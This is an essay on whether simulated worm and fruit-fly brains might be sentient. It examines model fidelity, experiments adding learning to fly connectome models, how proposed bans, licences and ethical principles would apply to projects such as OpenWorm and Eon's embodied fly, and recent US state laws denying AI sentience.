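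It is hard to say where a fidelity figure should come from. Suppose a researcher lists four things the model lacks (spontaneous activity, neuromodulation, learning and lasting states) and gives each a one-in-three chance of being unnecessary for sentience. If the four judgements are independent, the chance that none of them matters is (1/3)⁴, or about 0.012, and the final result is about 0.0007. But she may instead think there is a one-in-three chance that only wiring and fast signals matter, in which case all four are unnecessary together. Fidelity is then 0.33 and the final result is 0.02, which is 27 times higher even though her opinion of each feature is the same.

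None of these numbers was measured. No one knows which fly models, if any, are sentient, so no one can count how often a rough copy is good enough. Researchers also have no agreed way to measure how closely a model resembles a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues list the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the field's main problems, and in March 2026 Eon Systems was still drafting a framework for specifying the fidelity of emulations. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a network is sentient for some reason unrelated to flies. It is still useful for showing which disagreement matters most. Raising the probability that flies are sentient from 0.2 to 0.4 only doubles the result, while raising a model's fidelity from 0.0001 to 0.05 multiplies it by 500.

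### Adding dopamine and learning

How much an addition to the models would raise the fidelity figure also depends on whether the four missing features are independent. If we treat them as independent, faithfully copying any one of them would triple the figure. But if we assume that either all of them matter or none do, the figure wouldn't change until all four were in place.

Asis has made the most thorough attempt to add learning to the whole-brain model. Like Minnick's team, Asis let dopamine weaken the connections from active Kenyon cells to output neurons, in this case 18,674 connections. Asis then paired one smell with activity in 12 dopamine neurons. Activating these neurons in living flies works as punishment. After 30 pairings, the output neurons that promote approach responded to the smell at 0.3 spikes a second, down from 11.3. Their response to a smell that was not paired with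 punishment changed little.

The network could also hold more than one memory. When Asis punished a second smell, the network learned it 85.5 per cent as strongly as an untrained network had, and kept 88 per cent of what it had learned about the first. In another test the network drove a simulated body towards a smell, and punishment on arrival cut the body's walking speed from 2.14 millimetres a second to about 0.2. When dopamine came before the smell instead of after it, the speed recovered almost completely. The simulated fly went through this cycle four times out of four, but only with a rule that could strengthen synapses as well as weaken them. With a rule that could only weaken them, its speed never properly recovered.

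This would change the "learning" entry in the table to "present", but only for the simplest kind of learning, which is weak evidence of sentience. Trace conditioning is stronger evidence, but it depends on remembering the cue after it ends, and Asis lists activity that persists after a stimulus among the mechanisms the model still lacks.

Asis also had to make several changes by hand, including reversing the effect of 44 neurons in the antennal lobe and multiplying the input to the Kenyon cells by eight. The results depended on the choice to drop connections with fewer than five synapses. With those connections restored, the output neurons that promote avoidance changed too, and learning the second smell no longer did extra damage to the memory of the first.

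The most important gap is that nothing in the network itself yet marks damage as bad or sugar as good. The model has no sensors for pain or shock, so Asis switched on the dopamine neurons directly to simulate punishment. Simulated sugar activated none of the 307 dopamine neurons that signal reward. Another team had reported that about 200 of them responded in the same model with stronger synapses, but Asis could not get more than 17 to respond. Minnick and colleagues, who also imposed the punishment from outside, suggest letting the network's own dopamine neurons supply it. If a simulated injury activated those neurons through the copied wiring, and the simulated fly then learned to avoid whatever came before the injury, the model would have something much closer to the fly's own machinery for learning about harm.

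Asis lists four more programs from 2026 that add learning to fly connectomes. One covers the male's entire nervous system, and its maker reports that the learned change reverses when the punished smell is swapped. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) tested a model of the mushroom body with dopamine-driven learning under 200 combinations of unmeasured settings, and 95 let the model learn well. Recordings from living flies suggest that one type of Kenyon cell plays a fairly large part in coding smells, but only 26 of the 105 combinations that gave it a larger part let the model learn well. A modeller who adjusts the settings of any of these programs until it learns may therefore be moving it away from the living fly.

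### Hunger and other lasting states

Eon Systems lists hunger, arousal, mating, egg-laying and recent experience among the things that change how a living fly responds to a given stimulus. None of the fly models described here includes hunger, though it might be one of the easier states to imitate. Shiu and colleagues report that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and some of the neurons they connect to. A programmer could make those cells more sensitive when a simulated energy store ran low, and the model fly would then eat when hungry and stop when full.

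Simulating hunger by adjusting the sensitivity of a few sensory cells would make a convincing video but add little to the case for sentience. Hunger works in much the same way in the worm, and Birch does not count the worm's trade-off as evidence of sentience. A hunger state would matter more if it affected several behaviours at once and competed with danger in the circuits that hold the fly's memories and sense of direction.

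Lasting activity alone is not enough either. In Minnick and colleagues' untrained network, Kenyon cells kept firing after a smell had gone. This was a lasting state of a sort, but it was a by-product of overstrong synapses and stayed on once started. In living flies, the state that a passing shadow produces builds up and wears off. A model that showed the same build-up and recovery without being tuned to do so would fit the "lasting internal states" row better, and its builders could check the underlying activity against recordings from living flies.

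## Which proposed rules would already cover worm and fly emulations?

The fly models lack nearly everything that makes living flies sentience candidates, but a rule could still apply to them. Most of the rules that philosophers have proposed depend on factors such as the aim of the research, the researchers' beliefs or the animal whose wiring the model copies, rather than on what the model has achieved. A rule can therefore cover a crude model but not a better one.

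Four cases show how the rules differ. OpenWorm is an open project whose simulated worm has 302 identical neurons. Shiu's whole-brain fly model came out of a university laboratory and has no body. The company Eon runs a fly emulation that connects the same network to a body. The fourth case is a hypothetical future fly emulation that is "biologically faithful" and behaves as a living fly does. Zanichelli and colleagues use that term for an emulation that combines a complete wiring diagram, detailed modelling of each neuron's electrical behaviour, the various types of neural and non-neural cells, and chemical signalling.

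None of the proposals has legal force. Each is a recommendation by one or two academics, and no legislature has enacted any of them.

### Metzinger's ban until 2050

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global ban until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or indirectly and knowingly risks the emergence of synthetic phenomenology", meaning conscious experience in artificial systems. He proposed the ban because he fears that people will create huge numbers of conscious machines before anyone understands what suffering is or which machines are capable of it. The ban would cover experience of any kind, including experience that feels neither good nor bad. It would not exempt simple machines, and Metzinger thinks that a system with little intelligence might still suffer intensely.

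Metzinger's proposed ban concerns research that aims at the emergence of experience, and neither OpenWorm nor Shiu's team has that aim. OpenWorm aims to understand how a worm's behaviour emerges from its physiology, and Shiu's team wanted to predict which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. Metzinger's definition of the field does include "modeling" conscious systems on artificial hardware, which would cover Shiu's network if flies are conscious. But a model of a feeding reflex need not produce any experience, and if modeling a conscious system were enough, the ban would also cover ordinary simulations of human brain tissue. Metzinger can hardly intend that, since he wants much more research on how brains produce suffering.

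Eon is a harder case because its programme as a whole arguably aims at synthetic phenomenology, although the fly is only a step on the way. In its announcement of 8 March, Eon Systems (2026) wrote that a successful upload of a person "should feel like you". That could mean only that the upload would seem like you to your friends, but Eon also promises a version of you that is free from illness and death, which would be odd to offer if the upload had no experiences. Whether the ban covers the fly depends on whether a regulator would judge the programme or the single project, and Metzinger's wording doesn't specify which.

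The ban could still apply to Eon if it does not directly aim to create experience but knowingly risks doing so. Birch objects to the word "knowingly" because a person cannot know about a risk without believing in it, and he suspects that the vast majority of AI researchers do not believe their work could create sentience. In other matters such ignorance is no excuse. A drunk driver who believes he is driving safely is still reckless.

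A ban that applies only to people who knowingly take a risk could have odd results. In September 2026, after the release of the MaleCNS map, people posted videos of simulated flies playing Beat Saber and Doom, and according to Mineault, somebody set one up as a cryptocurrency trader. One Reddit user worried that people were torturing the virtual fly, while Mineault states flatly that virtual fly brains are not conscious. Suppose that two researchers run the same program. One has read Mineault and is convinced, while the other shares the Reddit user's worry but goes ahead anyway. Only the second knowingly takes a risk, so a researcher could stay outside the ban by never considering whether the flies might be conscious.

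Deleting "knowingly" would create a different problem, since researchers could then break the ban and have no way of finding out. Governments can set legal limits for drivers because they understand what makes driving dangerous, but Birch points out that nobody understands sentience well enough to say which kinds of AI research run an unacceptable risk of creating it.

An accurate fly emulation is a much clearer case than most, because its builders would know that they were copying an animal that many scientists think may be conscious. They would escape the ban only if they were sure that software cannot feel anything, as followers of Seth or Koch might be, since anyone else would find the risk hard to deny.

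The same reasoning could apply to the worm. Andrews thinks scientists should assume all animals are conscious, although Birch does not count the worm as a sentience candidate. A modeller who agreed with Andrews, and who thought copying a brain's function also copies its experience, would knowingly risk synthetic phenomenology by building an accurate worm emulation.

### A moratorium on clear pathways

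To avoid the problem of what researchers know, Birch considers drawing a moratorium around all research with a clear pathway to creating a sentience candidate. He lists three examples:

- research that emulates the nervous system of a biological sentience candidate, neuron by neuron
- work that artificially evolves virtual nervous systems
- attempts to build a minimal version of whatever a computational theory of consciousness requires, such as a small global workspace

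Birch thinks such a moratorium deserves discussion but leans towards a milder measure. The moratorium's scope does not depend on anyone's beliefs, so it is much easier to apply than Metzinger's ban.

The moratorium excludes OpenWorm because Birch classes the worm as an investigation priority rather than a sentience candidate. But if further research persuaded him or an expert panel that worms are candidates, the moratorium would cover OpenWorm even if the project's code had not changed.

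The fly models are probably covered already. Shiu's team modelled a sentience candidate's brain neuron by neuron, as the first item describes. Birch does not seem to require that an emulation succeed, so the network may be covered even if it is too crude to count as one. He remarks that such a moratorium would catch very simple systems that their designers generally assume are far too simple to be sentient. Eon's case is plainer still, because the company told the public that it had uploaded a fly and would have trouble denying to a regulator that it had tried to emulate one.

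The second item would cover some projects whatever animal they started from. Park's foraging agents, for example, came from simulated evolution applied to a compressed version of the fly's wiring. Doing the same with the worm's wiring would fall under the moratorium, but copying the worm faithfully would not. This distinction makes more sense if the worry is less about accurate copies than about evolution producing sentience by itself, which Birch imagines might happen over enough generations in his example of evolving virtual agents.

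### Licences for companies

Birch proposes a licensing scheme that would cover companies that attempt to create artificial sentience candidates and companies whose work carries "even a small risk" of creating one by accident. To get a licence, a company would have to sign up to a code of good practice, and help pay for writing one if none existed.

The relevant risk is creating a sentience candidate, which is a lower bar than creating a sentient being. A company would therefore need a licence if other reasonable people thought its product might feel, even if its own staff were certain that software cannot feel.

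Under this wording, Eon would already need a licence. Eon Systems' *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* describes the company as dedicated to producing the world's "highest-fidelity brain emulation". By Birch's parity claim, a good enough fly emulation would be a sentience candidate, so a company trying to build one is trying to create a candidate, even if it doesn't describe it that way and its current fly emulation falls far short.

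OpenWorm falls outside the scheme because it is not a company and the worm is not a candidate. A company working on the worm would be a closer case. If there is a small chance that research will lead to the worm being classed as a candidate, there is a small risk that an accurate worm emulation will turn out to be one too.

Birch's licensing scheme would cover "companies", so Shiu's model would need a licence at Eon but not at a university, though the network is the same. The hobbyists who ran fly emulations at home would not need one either. Birch may not intend this, since he bases the scheme partly on the regulation of animal experiments, which also applies to universities. The gap matters especially for flies, because the maps and models are public and anyone with a good computer can run the models.

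Birch makes four tentative suggestions for the code of practice, and they are fairly easy to apply to a fly:

1. The company explains how the benefits of the work, such as replacing experiments on animals, may balance its risks.
2. An independent panel assesses that explanation.
3. The company immediately publishes any behaviour that would count as a marker of sentience in an animal, so that others can evaluate it.
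4. The company discloses what work it is doing, and how many artificial sentience candidates of what type it is producing.

The third rule would have applied to the learning experiments by Minnick's team and by Asis if a company had run them, because learning to avoid a punished smell is a weak marker of sentience in a living fly. Eon's technical post partly meets the fourth, though Turaga complained that the company had not published enough for anyone to judge its model. Birch expects companies to resist this openness, but he says that panels reviewing animal experiments already keep commercial secrets.

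Alongside the licence, Birch proposes the run-ahead principle, under which regulation of sentient AI should go further than the risks of current technology would justify, to allow for the risks of credible future developments. The principle is meant for governments and places no direct requirement on modellers, so it does not cover any of the four cases by itself. But anyone who accepts it cannot dismiss a rule about fly emulations just because today's models are poor. They would also have to consider whether an accurate fly emulation is a credible prospect. Between 2024 and 2026, fly researchers went from a map of one brain to maps of the whole central nervous system in both sexes.

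### The same protection as a fly

The philosopher Susan Schneider made a more moderate proposal in 2020, which Birch quotes. She recommended that developers regularly test sophisticated, domain-general AI systems for consciousness. If a system is conscious, the law should protect it as it protects other sentient beings. If it is uncertain but there is "some reason to believe it may be" conscious, the law should give it the same protection as a precaution.

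The testing requirement would not cover any of the four cases, because even a perfect fly emulation would do only what a fly does and so would not be domain-general. The third recommendation would apply to the accurate fly emulation, and perhaps to the present models if "some reason" is a low enough bar.

A rule of equal protection would give an emulated fly no protection, at least if it means the protection that the copied animal receives. The main British law on animal experiments, the Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986, protects living vertebrates and cephalopods. The European Union's Directive 2010/63/EU has the same scope, apart from details about young animals. Neither covers insects or worms, so a researcher in London or Paris can give electric shocks to a thousand flies without a licence under either law, and the equality rule would let them do the same to emulated flies.

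American law, which matters more for a company in San Francisco, is no broader. The federal Animal Welfare Act excludes even rats and mice bred for research.

Birch objects to Schneider's rule for this reason. He points out that in a country where laboratory rats have no legal protection, someone could argue that an AI's claim to protection is no stronger than a rat's and conclude that the AI should have none. He wants "levelling up", laws that protect both animals and artificial systems against pointless suffering. He concedes that supporters still have to say what the laws would contain.

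A defender of Schneider could compare an emulated fly with a different animal, since her wording refers to "other sentient beings" and does not require a match with a fly. If British lawmakers matched it with a mouse, its owners would need a licence and an ethical review. But the emulation would then have more protection than a real fly, which is hard to justify when the real fly is more likely to be sentient.

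Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 created a committee that may report on whether the government has had due regard to animals' welfare in making policy, and ministers must respond to its reports. The Act covers vertebrates, cephalopods, crabs and lobsters. Ministers may extend it by regulation to other invertebrates, including flies, but not to an emulated fly, because a program is not an invertebrate.

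### Assuming the most

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg proposed that researchers assume any emulated system could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. He calls this the principle of assuming the most.

It is the only one of these proposals that could cover OpenWorm today, because it applies to emulations of any animal and sets no minimum chance of sentience. A critic can still deny that a network of identical neurons is an emulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, but this objection weakens as models improve.

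The rule's requirements depend on the animal. Someone who thinks worms deserve no consideration can give an emulated worm none. For the fly, the rule depends on the original animal's mental properties rather than its legal protection, so it avoids the problem with Schneider's rule. A researcher who takes seriously the possibility that flies feel pain should also take it seriously in the emulation. The equivalent of Wigglesworth's precaution before surgery would be to silence the emulated fly's network before deleting neurons or simulating an injury. This would take a programmer almost no effort unless the experiment needed an active network.

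Eon Systems lists Sandberg among its advisers, but its March 2026 technical post covered the engineering and its limits and did not discuss the treatment of the simulated flies.

### One chance in a thousand

In *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (2023), Jeff Sebo, one of the organisers of the New York Declaration, and Robert Long argue that people should give at least some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious. They count a chance of one in a thousand or higher as non-negligible.

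An accurate fly emulation exceeds this threshold. On the invented figures used earlier, it had a 6 per cent chance of being sentient, 60 times the threshold, and its chance of being conscious would be at least as high.

The present fly models are close to the threshold. On the same figures, a model qualifies if it has at least a 1 in 60 chance of copying enough of the brain. Of the two guesses about Eon's fly, 1 in 100 falls short and 1 in 20 passes. Nobody has measured this chance, so reasonable people could disagree about whether the rule applies and have no experiment to settle it. For these models, the numerical threshold is no more precise in practice than Birch's test of "realistic possibility".

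A worm emulation has to be a closer copy than a fly emulation to qualify, because worms are less likely to be sentient. If worms had a 5 per cent chance of being sentient, a worm emulation would need about a 1 in 15 chance of copying enough of the worm. OpenWorm's simulated worm probably falls short.

Sebo and Long propose that people weigh the interests of any being above the threshold, giving those interests less weight when the being is unlikely to be conscious. They do not propose a ban or a licence. For Eon's fly, their proposal might mean very little in practice.

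### Voluntary principles

Butlin and Lappas (2025), in *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, set out five principles for organisations to adopt publicly and of their own accord. They also suggest that investors and other funders could require them, but they deliberately leave legal requirements aside. In short, organisations should:

1. give priority to research on understanding and assessing AI consciousness, in order to prevent mistreatment and to learn its benefits and risks
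2. develop conscious systems only if doing so contributes significantly to those objectives, and only with effective measures to minimise suffering
3. proceed in phases, with strict safety protocols and advice from outside experts
4. share what they learn, except information that could help irresponsible people to create conscious systems
5. avoid overconfident or misleading statements about consciousness

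Butlin and Lappas address their principles to institutions that study AI consciousness and to those that do the most advanced AI research. The principles cover university laboratories and independent researchers, which Birch's licence leaves out. But OpenWorm and Shiu's team do not study AI consciousness, and their animal models have little to do with advanced AI, so on a strict reading the principles do not apply to them.

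Eon is a borderline case because of its ambitions, and the fifth principle suits it best. Butlin and Lappas warn against attracting money and attention by presenting conscious AI as a prize to win. Eon did not claim that its fly was conscious, but it announced an upload and described uploads as versions of people, which invites readers to infer that the fly was conscious. The same principle also covers overconfident denials. Butlin and Lappas write that organisations may explain why they think their systems are not conscious, but gain nothing by overstating this. Mineault's flat statement about virtual flies is a mild example, though he supports it by explaining how the demonstrations work.

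The principles would apply fully to an accurate fly emulation, since its builders would have good reason to think it might be conscious. The second principle would then allow the project only if it helped significantly to protect future artificial beings or to explain their consciousness. Replacing live flies in laboratories or making progress towards human uploads would not be enough by itself. Either could be an additional motive, but Butlin and Lappas say such motives call for extra care.

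Developers would also have to limit the harm. Butlin and Lappas suggest running fewer copies for less time. They borrow from the rules for animal experiments, under which researchers should replace animals where possible, use fewer of them and make procedures less painful. Reducing numbers matters more for software than for animals, because a programmer can copy a simulated fly instantly instead of having to breed it. Muñoz Arias, for example, ran a network 4,320 times to look for a rhythm in its legs.

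The fourth principle comes too late for some information. The wiring maps and Shiu's model are already public, and the hobbyists of September 2026 needed little else. A developer could still withhold the details that turned the public wiring into an accurate fly emulation. Butlin and Lappas would reserve such details for vetted experts and authorities. Birch's code could work alongside this, because a company can publish what its emulation does without publishing how to build it.

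### Avoiding doubtful cases

Eric Schwitzgebel advises developers not to build systems whose moral status is seriously debatable. His reasoning concerns AI systems that may or may not be persons. If people treat such a system as a person, they may sacrifice real human interests for something that isn't one, and if they don't, they may do a terrible wrong to something that is.

No one is likely to mistake an emulated fly for a person, so the advice applies only if it extends to lesser kinds of moral status. Schwitzgebel thinks that systems with less than human status raise the same difficulty in a more perplexing form. On that reading, an accurate fly emulation is a clear example of what to avoid, because reasonable people would disagree about the moral status of real flies and, separately, about that of the emulation.

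The sentience of the present models is not yet seriously debatable. A Reddit user's worry does not amount to a debate among informed people, and no fly modeller quoted so far argues that current models feel anything. OpenWorm is even further from being a doubtful case.

Chatbot developers could follow Schwitzgebel's advice by designing the chatbot to be clearly unconscious. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) recommend something similar for AI in general, "qualiaphobic" neural networks with the least possible capacity for consciousness. That option isn't open to someone emulating a fly, because if the fly's brain supports experience, removing whatever supports it would make the emulation less accurate. Schwitzgebel's advice therefore amounts to not building the emulation, which makes it one of the strictest proposals here on the future case, though one of the most lenient on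 the present ones.

### The verdicts together

"Covered" in this table means the wording of a proposal applies to the project. A covered project does not necessarily break the rule, since a licence or a duty of consideration can allow the work to continue.

| Proposal | OpenWorm | Fly whole-brain model | Eon's embodied fly | Future accurate fly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metzinger's ban until 2050 | Not covered | Not covered | Arguable, because of Eon's long-term aim | Covered, unless its builders are sure that software cannot feel |
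| Moratorium on clear pathways | Not covered | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| Birch's licence | Not covered | Covered only in a company's hands | Covered | Covered if a company builds it |
| Schneider's equal protection | Not covered | Doubtful, and would give nothing | Doubtful, and would give nothing | Covered, but gives nothing if the fly is the comparison |
| Sandberg's principle | Covered if it counts as an emulation | Covered if it counts as an emulation | Covered, by Eon's own description | Covered |
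| Sebo and Long's threshold | Probably not covered | Depends on a guess about fidelity | Depends on a guess about fidelity | Covered |
| Butlin and Lappas's principles | Not covered | Not covered | Partly, on public statements | Covered |
| Schwitzgebel's advice | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if it extends beyond persons |

More of the proposals would cover Eon's fly than Shiu's model, although both use the same simulated brain. The difference comes from Eon being a company, its stated ambitions and its description of the fly as an upload, not from the fly's body.

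### What legislatures have done

At least nine American state legislatures have instead introduced or enacted laws denying that AI systems can have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho enacted one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed such a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026.

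Tennessee has since joined the states with such a law. According to FastDemocracy, which tracks legislation, the law became Public Chapter 781 on 28 April 2026. The law firm Orrick lists the Senate version, SB 837, among state laws on personhood. In Tennessee's statutes, the word "person" now excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software programs, computer hardware and machines of any type. James (2026) reports in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* that in September the Kentucky legislator Adrielle Camuel proposed a similar law that would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability.

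All four cases are software programs, so none of them can be a legal person in Tennessee. This makes no difference to an emulated fly, because a living fly is not a legal person either and the proposals above concern precautions rather than personhood.

Bills that deny sentience could matter more. Missouri's HB 1746 would declare AI systems nonsentient "for all purposes under state law". Ohio's *H. B. No. 469* would also declare AI systems nonsentient, and it defines AI as software, machines or systems capable of "simulating humanlike cognitive functions", including learning and problem solving. OpenWorm and Shiu's original model cannot learn, so they probably fall outside the definition. An accurate fly emulation would learn, so making an emulation more accurate could lead Ohio to declare it nonsentient, although a court might doubt that a fly's learning is humanlike.

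Neither kind of measure stops anyone from building sentient software. According to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025), the Ohio bill would require developers to put safety first when designing AI systems, but it concerns what AI may own, run or be liable for, and does not protect the systems themselves. The effect on emulations would be indirect, because a state agency that wanted to set up a licensing scheme like Birch's would have to contradict its own legislature by saying that some programs might be sentient.

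The Regulatory Review criticises all these laws for having no expiry date and no procedure for reviewing the science. It suggests a ten-year limit, or a compulsory review if a body such as the National Academies finds that scientific understanding has changed. It contrasts the laws with Britain's animal sentience law, whose standing committee can advise as the evidence develops.

The EU comes closest to officially recognizing the problem. According to *Digital minds in 2025*, the code of practice under the EU's AI Act lists risks to non-human welfare among those developers should consider when identifying systemic risks. The code covers the largest general-purpose AI models, so it does not apply to worm or fly emulations. It is also voluntary, although companies can follow it to show that they comply with the Act.

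### No agreed test of an accurate copy

Several of the verdicts depend on whether a model is an emulation or how good an emulation it is. Lawyers would need a standard for this, and none exists yet. Eon Systems promised a fidelity framework, which it expected to share "in the medium-term future", but it did not appear to have published it by early December.

Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose using functional tests to decide which biological details an emulation can leave out. The Carboncopies Foundation would also compare activity inside the network with patterns known from living flies, such as the rhythms of the circuits that generate movement.

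The choice between these approaches affects which emulations a rule covers. A test of behaviour alone could cover a model like Brunton's worm-brained fly, and a count of neurons alone would cover Shiu's network. Sebo and Long's threshold requires an estimate of how likely a given shortfall in fidelity is to matter for experience, which no fidelity test can provide without a theory of consciousness.

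A company should probably not write the standard by itself. Eon gains publicity and investment if its fly scores highly, but under a licensing scheme or a moratorium, a high score would bring inspections or a halt. Eon would then have reason to inflate the score in one setting and understate it in another. It has in effect already done both, by announcing an upload and then listing reasons it is not one.

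## Should restrictions start before any vertebrate brain is emulated?

Laws on animal experiments mostly begin with vertebrates. A government that applied the same line to software would leave worm and fly models alone and act only when somebody emulated a fish or a mouse. That could happen soon, since The Decoder reported in March 2026 that Eon planned to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years. The date looks optimistic. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) mentions mouse models that cover only patches of visual cortex and have at most 75,000 neurons, about a thousandth of that number. Even so, a government that wants a rule in place before a mouse brain is emulated has to decide soon whether restrictions should start with flies.

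### The case for starting with insects

Rules usually take longer to make than models. In about two years, fly modellers went from a brain without a body to simulated flies that hobbyists could run at home. Metzinger called for his ban in 2021, and no legislature has adopted it or any of the milder proposals since. Britain did act quickly when it added crabs and octopuses to its animal sentience bill soon after Birch's 2021 review. But that bill was already before Parliament, and a law about animals does not obviously cover emulated ones.

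A rule is also easier to make while it affects few people. Birch asks whether anyone who could return to the 1950s would stop the creation of fast-growing chickens for intensive farming. Preventing that industry would have been far easier than dismantling it is now. He adds that emulating animal nervous systems has little obvious commercial value, so no large industry would yet fight a restriction. But lawmakers would be writing rules for something nobody has built, and Birch admits it is unclear what a code of practice for this work should contain.

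Birch also thinks that treating a sentient being as if it felt nothing is usually a worse mistake than protecting something that feels nothing, because it tends to do terrible harm. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that this depends on how often each mistake happens and how bad it is, which is what is in dispute. Their reply has some force against restricting today's fly models, because nearly every warning that one is sentient would probably be false. It has less force against preparing a rule for better models.

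### How quickly the numbers could grow

A laboratory has to breed live flies, but anyone with the hardware can copy a simulated one in moments. Published running speeds give some idea of how much simulation is possible. In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) fits a 166,700-neuron model of the male fly's brain and nerve cord onto one low-cost chip. The chip took an average of 86.83 milliseconds to simulate each 100 milliseconds while feeding pictures of handwritten digits into the network's visual neurons. Wang's team ran the sugar test in Shiu's model on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips, more than 18 times faster than a living brain would.

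Someone willing to wait needs neither machine. *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture* (2026) tests the full female network on ordinary processors, and webgpu-fly's *A real fly brain* is a hobby project that runs a fly model from a web link on a phone or laptop. Players who win its game get a link that replays the simulation for anyone who opens it.

| Hardware | What it simulated | Time for one simulated second | Source |
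|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor | Female brain, sugar test | 4.4 seconds | Wang and colleagues |
| Laptop browser | Fly brain model | About 4 seconds | webgpu-fly |
| One low-cost chip | Male brain and nerve cord, handwritten digits | 0.87 seconds | Ye |
| 12 Loihi 2 chips | Female brain, sugar test | 0.054 seconds | Wang and colleagues |
| 12 Loihi 2 chips | Female brain, every neuron firing about 40 times a second | 5.8 seconds | Wang and colleagues |

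On the earlier guess that flies have a 20 per cent chance of being sentient, a laboratory that always keeps 10,000 live flies (an invented figure) counts for 0.2 × 10,000, or 2,000 sentient flies. One of Ye's chips simulates about 1.15 days of fly activity per day. On the lower guess for Eon's fly, 0.0006, each chip counts for about 0.0007 of a sentient fly, so matching the laboratory would take 2.9 million chips. With an accurate emulation, at 6 per cent, it would take only about 29,000. A large company could afford that many chips and fill them with copies in an afternoon.

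The calculation assumes that experience scales with simulated time, so a brain running twice as fast feels twice as much per day. It also assumes that an accurate fly would run as fast as a crude one, which is unlikely. Wang's system is fast when few neurons fire, and the sugar test involves only about 0.3 per cent of them. When the whole network was active, it ran more than five times slower than real time. Spontaneous activity is one of the main things present models lack, and adding it would slow them down because more neurons would fire.

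Counting flies does not measure how well or badly they fare. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) concentrates on the number of individuals and treats the size of their welfare as a separate problem, because estimating welfare requires predicting what future digital minds will be like inside.

### The case for waiting

Researchers in Britain and the EU can shock live flies without a licence, and people kill vast numbers of flies with traps, swatters and insecticide. A law that stopped the same researchers from sending a "punishment" signal to a simulated fly would protect the simulation but not the live fly, which is more likely to be able to suffer.

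This objection counts against protecting only the emulations, but Birch proposes protecting the animals too. He wants companies that farm insects to need a licence if no welfare rules yet cover the animals, and he extends this to investigation priorities such as insect larvae and nematode worms. His licence for artificial sentience covers only work that might create sentience candidates. A company that farmed maggots would therefore need a licence, while one that emulated a maggot's brain probably would not, so his scheme does not put software ahead of animals.

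A second reason to wait is that the models may teach scientists a great deal and eventually spare animals. Birch notes that researchers now learn about brains largely by injuring them or altering their genes, and that an emulation would let them make far more precise changes. So far, it is hard to see any reduction in animal use. Shiu's team checked its model's predictions on live flies, so the model led to some fly experiments while replacing others. An emulation could replace flies only if scientists trusted it to behave like them, but that likeness would also make it a sentience candidate, with a stronger claim to protection the closer the likeness became.

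A wide rule might also discredit concern for sentience. Birch notes that a moratorium on clear pathways would miss the chatbots that people argue about. Someone who hears that the government has banned a browser game about a fly, but has no rule for a chatbot that describes its fears, may conclude that the subject is silly. Nobody seems to have tested whether people would react this way, but campaigners for insects have reason to worry.

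Finally, rules for software could draw attention away from animals. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Birch says he worries less about simulated evolution than about lumps of human brain tissue grown in a dish, and less about those than about the trillions of animals that people already mistreat. But attention to emulated flies might also draw attention to real ones, since it is hard to ask whether a copy of a fly can suffer without asking whether the fly can.

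### Tiny chances and huge numbers

Some people would settle the question by multiplying the chance that a simulated fly feels something by the number of flies that could be simulated. With enough flies, even a very small chance might outweigh any human interest at stake.

Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong show where this leads in their review of books by Birch and Jeff Sebo. There are roughly 10¹⁹ insects alive. Suppose insects have a 10 per cent chance of being sentient, and a sentient insect has a millionth of a human's capacity for feeling. Insects would then carry the weight of 10¹² people, and a panel that represented every species in proportion to its weight would have about a hundred seats for insects for every seat for humans. Microbes have a far lower chance of sentience but are far more numerous, so including them could outweigh insects in turn. Sebo calls this "Pascal's bugging".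 He accepts in principle that a large enough population of ants could matter more than humanity, but gives practical reasons for not acting on it yet, such as how little people know about giving insects good lives.

The same method gives emulated flies very little weight. If a model like Eon's has a 0.0006 chance of sentience and a millionth of a person's capacity, 1.7 billion copies would equal one person. Accurate emulations would need about 17 million. Matching the insects already alive would take about 17 quintillion accurate emulations, so anyone persuaded by the arithmetic should spend nearly all their effort on living insects. Defenders of an early rule can reply that a government can easily stop people from making a billion simulated flies but can do little for 10¹⁹ wild insects. That is fair for wild insects, but not for those in farms and laboratories.

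Sebo also considers a stricter approach, under which people should assume that any possible harm will happen. Applied to software, it would give every fly simulation running in a browser tab the full moral weight of a fly. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong doubt that he means it literally, since a one-in-a-trillion chance of harm can't justify acting as though the harm were certain. They don't say whether readers should accept the radical conclusions or treat them as proof that a premise is wrong. Either way, their review gives a reason not to defend a rule about fly models by multiplication alone, because the same calculation would justify much larger demands that hardly any supporter of the rule would accept.

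The burden of proof is also disputed. Precaution can mean avoiding harm to something that might feel, or refusing to restrict people's liberty until there is good evidence of harm to others. John Stuart Mill favoured the second. Under his version, nobody could yet restrict work on a fly model, and it is unclear how much evidence about an emulation would ever be enough.

### Why Birch would regulate but not ban

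Birch treats an accurate insect emulation as a sentience candidate, but he told 80,000 Hours that outlawing attempts at brain emulation would be a mistake. He sees "a certain inconsistency" in stopping this research for fear of creating sentience when it could replace experiments on animals that clearly are sentient. He thinks the field has had too little publicity and investment.

The two views are compatible because candidacy only obliges people to consider which precautions are proportionate. Birch also thinks an animal is more likely to be sentient than its emulation, so replacing animals with emulations would reduce expected harm unless researchers then ran far more experiments. For that reason, he insists that people must not be free to inflict whatever they like on emulations.

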